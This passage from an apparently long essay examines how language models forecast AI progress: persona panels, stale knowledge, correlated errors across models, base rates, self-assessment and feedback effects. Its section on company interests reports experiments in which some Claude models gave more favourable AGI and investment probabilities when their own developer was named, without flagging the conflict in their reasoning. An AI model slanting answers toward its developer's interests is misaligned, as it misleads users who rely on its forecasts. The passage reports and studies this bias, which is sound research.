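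The choice of personas partly explains why they disagreed so little. Iadisernia and Camassa kept only neutral biographies and removed economists described as optimistic or skeptical, who were the most likely to disagree. Their result shows that different job descriptions produce little disagreement, but personas with strong opinions might produce more.

A panel of personas can make a forecast look far more certain than it is. The personas' forecasts of next year's inflation typically differed by a few hundredths of a percentage point, but from 2013 to 2023 their median was off by 0.95 points on average. The human economists' median was off by 1.00 point, so they were no more accurate, but their wider disagreement was a better sign of how wrong the forecast might be. Averaging the personas' forecasts can't correct this error, because nearly all of them share it.

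### Personas on questions about AI

In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) used personas to estimate what AI can do. Their main models were GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, both from 2025. On each of three cybersecurity benchmarks, they hid one AI agent's score, showed the model the other scores, and had five expert personas estimate the missing one. The average error was 4.5 to 6.1 points, compared with 12 to 20 points when the other agents' average score was used as the estimate.

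Lorenz and Fritz then kept the personas but removed the names of the agents and the benchmark. The correlation between estimated and actual scores fell from 0.97 to −0.22 on one benchmark and from 0.92 to −0.40 on another. Uninformed guessing tends to produce a negative correlation here because when the hidden agent is strong, the remaining scores are lower on average, so a guess based on them is lower too.

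Most of the accuracy came from including the agents' names, and an expert persona could not make up for leaving them out. The personas' forecasts were also overconfident, since their plausible ranges contained the true score only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. But these scores already existed, so the test measures how well a model can infer a result rather than predict progress.

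Bertolotti and Mari used a persona panel to look further ahead in *An LLM-based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution* (2025). They gave copies of GPT-4o mini randomly drawn nationalities, educational backgrounds and specialties, and had them answer questions about the future of generative AI over five rounds. The panel produced ratings from 1 to 5 and themes such as geopolitical tension and regulation, neither of which can be scored the way a probability can.

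*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes a panel of 50 virtual experts, also copies of GPT-4o mini, in 40 roles such as technology futurist and policy analyst. The paper says the variety of roles made the forecasts more accurate. Testing this would require comparing the panel with 50 runs of the same model without roles, and a comparison of that kind in the European Central Bank test showed no gain.

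Studies comparing the AGI dates that the same model gives with and without a persona are hard to find. If a persona moved a model's date from 2035 to 2045, nobody could yet tell whether the forecast had improved.

### Whose views a persona selects

A persona can change a model's answer without adding knowledge, because the training text contains the views of many groups and the persona can make the model imitate one group more than the others. Iadisernia and Camassa cite an example from economics: models given personas with political leanings reproduced the partisan differences in inflation expectations found in surveys of people.

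As a simplified example, suppose that published estimates for some AI milestone are around 10% among superforecasters and 40% among AI researchers. A model that weights both groups equally would output 25%. With a superforecaster persona, it might put 80% of the weight on the superforecasters and output 16%. With a researcher persona, it might put 80% on the researchers and output 34%.

| Persona | Forecast | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if it does not |
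|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecaster | 16% | 0.706 | 0.026 |
| None | 25% | 0.563 | 0.063 |
| AI researcher | 34% | 0.436 | 0.116 |

The model has the same evidence in all three cases. The best persona is the one whose group turns out to be closer to the truth, so the user would have to know in advance which group that is to choose the right persona.

A user asking about AI doesn't know which kind of forecaster the model should imitate. In the 2022 tournament on existential risk, domain experts were less wrong about AI than superforecasters, so a model would have done better to imitate the experts. By spring 2026, however, the LEAP panel's superforecasters expected faster progress than its experts on at least one measure. A superforecaster persona might therefore make a model more or less cautious, depending on which year's opinions are more common in its training text.

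Sarma and colleagues find that supporters and skeptics of early AGI dates both hold defensible positions, and they expect the disagreement to last until AGI either arrives or demonstrably fails to. Choosing a persona for the model can therefore mean taking a side, and a reader who sees only the final probability won't know that the user did so.

Researchers could test this on short-term AI questions by giving a model the same information and method with no persona, a superforecaster persona and a researcher persona. Differences in accuracy would be hard to detect. If scores varied as much as in the first prompt study, researchers would need about 950 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a 0.005 improvement in the Brier score. Measuring how much the personas shift the forecasts would be much easier, because researchers could compare the three sets of answers, including AGI dates, as soon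 as they collected them.

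## Why predicting AI is a special problem for AI models

A better prompt can't supply facts that a model lacks, and it may not undo errors the model learned in training. At least seven sources of error affect models' forecasts about AI. People face versions of all seven, some of them milder, and the errors don't all bias forecasts in the same direction.

### Stale knowledge

A model used without search or other tools has no information about AI progress after its training cutoff. This matters more for AI than for slow-moving subjects, because the record on an AI benchmark can go from poor to nearly perfect in less than two years. A model that is a year out of date can still give roughly the right population for France.

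Suppose a model's training text ends in January 2025, when the record on a benchmark is 10%, and the odds of a correct answer double every four months. By January 2026, when a user asks the model what the record will be in July, the true record is 47%.

| What the model assumes | Record in January 2026 | Odds double every | Forecast for July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing has changed since the cutoff | 10% | 4 months | 24% |
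| Search supplies the current record and the current pace | 47% | 4 months | 72% |
| Search supplies the current record, but the model uses an older, slower pace | 47% | 8 months | 60% |

Most of the error here comes from the starting point, so search corrects most of it. The model can still misjudge the pace of progress if it finds only the latest score.

A model without search could also reach 72% by extending the trend over all 18 months since its cutoff. To do that, it has to know when its knowledge ends, and models are often wrong about this. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) tested models on facts from different quarters. Llama-3.3-70B did no better than guessing on facts from after the second quarter of 2021, but it still claimed to know facts from as late as early 2023. Its developer gives a cutoff of December 2023, ten quarters after the measured one. Two Qwen models claimed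 to know about 70% of the facts but got only 36% to 37% right, when guessing would get 27%. The size of these gaps depends on the facts in the test, and a model's training data probably includes more about a famous AI release than about an obscure event from the same month.

A model's knowledge may not have a single end date. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found several partial cutoffs in some models, possibly from different stages of training. It also describes a model that gave health advice based on outdated thresholds without expressing any doubt. A model's forecast about AI could also mix old and new facts.

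Outdated knowledge usually makes forecasts of AI capabilities too low. Human forecasters can have the same problem, as the AI Digest respondents did when they started from an old revenue figure. The best remedy is to give the forecaster the current record with several earlier ones and their dates.

### Echoes of old forecasts

Training text contains decades of predictions about AGI, and an article from 2020 stays in that text even after its author has changed the forecast. If a model trained on ten old articles that predicted AGI in 2060 and five new ones that predicted it in 2035 averaged the dates, it would answer 2052. A person reading the same articles would probably give the newer ones more weight.

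Models seem to share some biases with the people who wrote their training text. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared three models' errors with those of Metaculus users in five subject areas. On questions that resolved before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the models' and users' average biases correlated at 0.87 across the five areas. On technology questions, both overestimated probabilities by about 25 percentage points on average. Spiro concludes that the models inherited human biases.

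The evidence for this is thin. Five subject areas give only five data points, and the human figure for technology comes from 16 questions. The models and people also forecast many of the same events, so if several likely events happened not to occur, both groups would look too optimistic even if neither had learned from the other.

The technology result also shows that an echo doesn't necessarily make forecasts too cautious. Old predictions include many inventions that never arrived, and newer text includes optimistic claims by AI company leaders. For AGI, echoes probably lead models to predict later dates than people now do, because human forecasts have moved much earlier since 2020. Whether the models' dates are too late depends on when AGI arrives.

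Kauk suspects that models' estimates of AI risk repeat published ones, and suggests checking whether models still give similar estimates when developers leave published figures out of the training text. That would be expensive. A user could instead ask a model to give the date of each forecast it relies on and explain what has changed since, although evidence that this works is hard to find.

### Errors that models share

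Asking several models helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose *n* forecasts each have an error with variance σ², and any two errors have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their sum has *n* terms of σ² and *n*(*n* − 1) terms of ρσ². Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of their average:

Variance of the average = σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*]

The second part shrinks as forecasts are added, but ρ stays however many there are. The same formula gives the number of independent forecasts that would be equally useful:

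Effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces this calculation to Kish's 1965 work on survey sampling. The table shows how quickly adding forecasts stops helping.

| Correlation between errors | 3 forecasts | 10 forecasts | 100 forecasts | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 | None |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
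| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The last row uses the average correlation that Spiro found between GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 resolved Metaculus questions. Spiro cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The paper puts the three models' effective number at about 1.3, but at that correlation 1.3 is the limit however many models are used, and the effective number for three is 1.18.

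A correlation of 0.77 somewhat overstates how much the models share mistakes. If two ideal forecasters both give 70% to an event with a true probability of 70%, their errors will be identical whether or not it happens, though neither made a mistake. But the models also made many avoidable errors. Their best Brier score was 0.161, while the Metaculus community, which could follow the news, scored 0.084 on the same questions.

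Better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. In one of its datasets, two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

Forecasts that people build with similar data and methods have the same weakness. Dudley and Eisenberg (2025), in *Not All Accuracy Is Equal*, found an average correlation of about 0.60 among research groups' models of US COVID-19 cases. In an official project that combined 28 models, the median model's error was 0.87 times that of a simple baseline. If the errors had been independent, averaging should have reduced this to about 0.87/√28 = 0.16. With a correlation of 0.60, the formula predicts

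0.87 × √(0.60 + 0.40/28) = 0.68

The combined forecast actually scored 0.66, barely better than the best single model's 0.67. The close match is partly luck, because the correlation comes from forecasts of cases and the error figures from a study of deaths.

Merging forecasts helps more when the forecasters are good but make different mistakes. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) tested this at the forecasting company Mantic in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*. They tried every allowed way to divide five forecasts among five models on 113 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. The best combination used two forecasts from a version of gpt-oss-120b that Mantic had trained for forecasting, and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

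Grok 4 ranked third in accuracy on its own, but leaving it out lowered the team's score by about 1.7 points, on a scale where always forecasting 50% scores 0 and perfect forecasts score 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1, because each could largely replace the other. Aitchison and colleagues chose the best team using the same questions they scored it on and calculated no confidence intervals, so the exact gains are uncertain.

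Weak forecasters can also make a combined forecast less accurate, as they did in Metaculus's spring tournament. In the summer tournament, according to Wilson, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the Pros, compared with −0.26 for the top ten.

Shared errors make agreement look like stronger evidence than it is, as with the narrow range of AI risk estimates that Kauk collected. These errors can push forecasts in either direction.

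### Base rates when the trend accelerates

Predicting events from their past average rate works well for coups or election upsets, whose frequency changes slowly, but badly for events that are becoming more frequent. Suppose AI solves one open problem of a given kind in the first year, then two, four and eight in the next three years. The average is 3.75 a year, but if the doubling continues, AI will solve 16 in the fifth year. Many forecasting systems lean toward the lower figure because their prompts tell the model to start from a base rate or consider what happens if nothing changes.

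Superforecasters made a similar assumption about spending in the 2022 tournament on existential risk. A post by Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute compares their forecasts with the default values in a model by Epoch AI. The superforecasters expected spending on AI training runs to grow by 6.4% to 11% a year, while Epoch's range was 34% to 91%. Over six years, spending would multiply by 1.5 to 1.9 at the superforecasters' rates and by 6 to 49 at Epoch's. The tournament's experts were nearly as cautious as the superforecasters, at 5.7% to 19.5% a year. Epoch's figures are assumptions too, so the comparison doesn't show which method was right.

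Alexander calls AI a "forecasting anomaly", a field where techniques that work elsewhere seem to fail. Alexander also reports that some experts don't agree that there is a problem. The forecasters may have had bad luck, since one unusually fast period of progress can make many related forecasts wrong.

Repeated forecasts can help distinguish between these explanations. If forecasters update properly each year, progress should beat their median forecast about half the time. The chance of this happening four years in a row would be 1 in 16, so such a run would be suspicious but not conclusive. The record is less one-sided than that, since the AI Digest survey's benchmark forecasts for 2025 were fairly close to the actual results.

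Bad luck is a weaker explanation for why some methods did better than others. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) credits successful predictions of AI capabilities largely to people who trusted straight-line trends on logarithmic graphs, even when the results sounded like science fiction. A chance run of fast progress would also have favored those people, but they had a reason to expect it beforehand.

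Extending a steady trend on a logarithmic graph could underestimate progress if AI begins to do much of the research that improves AI. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* extends the past trend by three years and projects an improvement twice as large as the one from GPT-4o to GPT-5. According to the paper, AI contributions to research could speed this up. METR (2025) describes a possible acceleration in which progress that would otherwise take much longer happens in months, but reports that experts disagree about how dramatic the effects would be.

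A forecaster can also err in the other direction, by extending a capability trend to 2035 and missing a collapse in investment or strict limits on chips. Nardo argues that politics, geopolitics and the economy increasingly determine what happens with AI, and that extending trends is a poor way to predict them. In *What 2026 Looks Like*, an older set of predictions by Daniel Kokotajlo, most of the technical claims held up but most of the political and cultural ones did not.

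Relying on base rates has mostly led both people and models to underestimate the speed of AI progress. A forecaster can reduce this error by making a forecast for each of several growth rates, including one in which progress slows, and updating the probability of each rate as new results arrive.

### Values and company interests

A model's forecast about AI can affect the reputation and income of the company that made the model. *Value Leakage* tested whether this connection changes models' answers about AGI.

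The researchers showed each model a post by Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of language models. One version argued that LLMs "are not the royal road" to AGI. They added a tag naming Anthropic, Meta, Google, DeepSeek, OpenAI or xAI, then asked for the probability that any company would reach AGI through language models by 2035. The tag should make no difference, because the question covers every company. For each of three wordings, each model answered 1,000 times per company tag and 1,000 times with no tag.

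The table shows how many percentage points the average probability rose or fell when the tag named the model's own developer instead of another company.

| Model | Plain wording | Formal wording | Casual wording | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +2.6 | +1.3 | +4.5 | +2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +2.2 | +1.4 | +6.0 | +3.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +2.4 | +0.4 | −0.3 | +0.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | −1.2 | −0.5 | +1.0 | −0.2 |
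| GPT-5.4 | +0.3 | −0.1 | −1.0 | −0.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.5 | +0.4 | −9.7 | −3.9 |

With so many answers, even a difference of half a point can be statistically significant, so consistency across wordings matters more than significance. GPT-5.5's differences were all significant but changed direction with the wording, which suggests no general preference for OpenAI. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 gave higher probabilities when the post tagged Anthropic, under all three wordings.

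The models' written reasoning mostly didn't mention a possible conflict of interest, so a user reading it would have had little warning. In a related test, a user considering an investment asked whether the AI bubble would burst within five years. Claude Opus 4.7 gave a probability 6.5 points lower when the investment was in Anthropic than when it was in another company.

It is less certain that values cause these differences. The researchers infer the values from the answers, and a company's name could also change which facts and opinions a model draws on. Gemini's average shift was the largest and went against Google, so loyalty to its developer can't explain it. The researchers also developed most of their tests on Claude models first, which may make those models look worse than the others.

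An average shift of about three points is small compared with the effect of changing the definition of AGI. But the experiment can't detect a bias that is the same whichever company the post names. All six companies benefit if people believe that language models lead to AGI, and a model that favored this view in general would show no difference between tags.

The researchers also tried to reduce bias in another task, where a donation to charity depended on the model's estimate of a quantity, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. Anthropic's standard instructions for its chat app cut the bias by more than half for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Adding "Don't give a biased answer" had little effect on Opus 4.7. For AGI questions, a simple precaution is to leave out company names and ask models from several developers.

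People have similar conflicts of interest, and company leaders have much larger ones. Readers can usually tell who a leader works for, but a model's answer might appear in a report that doesn't name the model.

### What models know about their own abilities

Being an example of the technology would help a model forecast AI only if it could accurately estimate its own abilities, and models tend to overestimate them.

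Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks before trying it. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most did better than chance at telling which tasks they could solve. Newer and larger models were generally no better at making this distinction, except in the Claude family.

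In another experiment, models could accept or decline nine programming contracts, earning $1 for a success and losing $1 for a failure. The researchers chose tasks so that each model could solve about half. A model that accepted only the tasks it could solve would have earned about 50 cents per contract offered, while one that accepted every contract would have roughly broken even. Even after seeing their earlier failures, all the models still predicted that they would succeed more than half the time. Claude Sonnet 3.5 earned more as it went on, but mainly because it accepted fewer contracts, and it got no better at predicting which tasks it could solve.

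Models can remain overconfident even after finishing a task. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), a Gemini model that had finished working on its tasks estimated a 77% success rate, but its actual rate was 22%. Asking models to look for bugs in their work made their estimates more realistic. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) tested 12 models on 38 tasks and found that models' ratings of their ability and the effort needed predicted success better than their stated confidence did.

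Barkan and colleagues cite a study in which models typically predicted their own performance on trivia and drawing questions about as accurately as people predicted theirs, or more so.

Whatever models know about their own behavior may also be general knowledge about AI. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked 12 models how often they would do things such as abandon a correct answer when a user objects, then measured the correlation between predicted and actual rates across situations.

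| Basis for the prediction | Correlation with actual behavior |
|---|---|
| The model describes itself, given a general description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model describes itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model describes "capable AI agents in general", given the same questions | 0.28 |
| Average measured behavior of other models | 0.53 |

Asking a model about itself worked no better than asking it about AI in general, and measurements of other models worked much better than either. Larger, newer models had no detectable advantage in self-knowledge.

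These tests concern existing models, and studies of whether a model can predict its successor's abilities are hard to find. Self-knowledge would probably help little with such predictions, because a successor may have different training data, more computing power and new methods, none of which its predecessor can discover by examining itself. A model that knew it could solve exactly 40% of a set of tasks would still need the scores of earlier models to estimate how fast performance is rising, and a human forecaster can look up those scores too.

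Overconfidence could lead a model to overestimate current AI and predict AGI too early. Stale knowledge pushes its predictions later, because a new model's training text mostly describes older systems. Benchmark scores correct both errors, so a forecaster should use them rather than a model's assessment of its own abilities.

### Unpublished results and feedback

AI companies know about results that nobody outside has seen. An internal OpenAI system produced the Navier–Stokes proof, so outside forecasters who gave such a result a 5% chance that summer could not test the system.

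Forecasting skill can't replace inside information. Suppose that in 5% of cases that look identical from outside, a company has an unpublished breakthrough that it will announce this year. An outsider's best forecast is a 5% chance of an announcement in every case, while an employee who knows whether the company has the breakthrough can be right every time. Search doesn't help a model here, and human outsiders face the same limit.

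Todd found company leaders' forecasts the most accurate. Private information may partly explain this, although leaders also influence what their companies build and when they release it. Lacking that information can lead outsiders to overestimate progress as well as underestimate it, since a company may know about a failed training run or a delay. Earlier disclosure by companies would narrow the gap between what insiders and outsiders know. Until then, outsiders can treat insiders' statements as evidence while allowing for their interest in sounding optimistic, as Dan Mayland did with Demis Hassabis's remark about the Millennium Prize Problems.

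Forecasts can also change what they predict. Alexander suggests that if AI systems could forecast AI well, people working on AI safety could quickly use those forecasts in policy and grant decisions. A forecast that AGI will arrive soon could delay AGI by leading governments to restrict AI, or speed it up by persuading investors to spend more.

In an invented example, AGI has a 35% chance of arriving by 2035 if nobody publishes a forecast. Governments respond to published forecasts, and every 10 points in the forecast lead to restrictions that lower the chance by 5 points. Publishing 35% would reduce the real chance to 17.5%, so the forecast would make itself wrong. To be right, a forecast *f* has to allow for the response:

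*f* = 35% − 0.5*f*, so *f* = 23.3%

If investors responded instead, and every 10 points in the forecast raised the chance by 5, the correct forecast would be 70%. Real responses are probably much weaker and harder to predict, but a forecaster with a large audience has to estimate both the technology's progress and the response to the forecast. Conditional forecasts for different policies reduce the problem, because the assumed response is part of each forecast's condition.

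Human forecasts can have the same effect, but model forecasts could have a larger one if many governments and companies consult the same few systems, because a shared error would influence many decisions at once.

There is little evidence yet that models' forecasts influence even other forecasters. Spiro examined 179 Metaculus questions open before and after ChatGPT's release. The community's forecasts moved toward the models' answers, but after accounting for movement toward the actual outcome, the remaining effect was small and not statistically significant (p = 0.36). The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size, and experienced forecasters may be less likely than most people to copy a model's answer.
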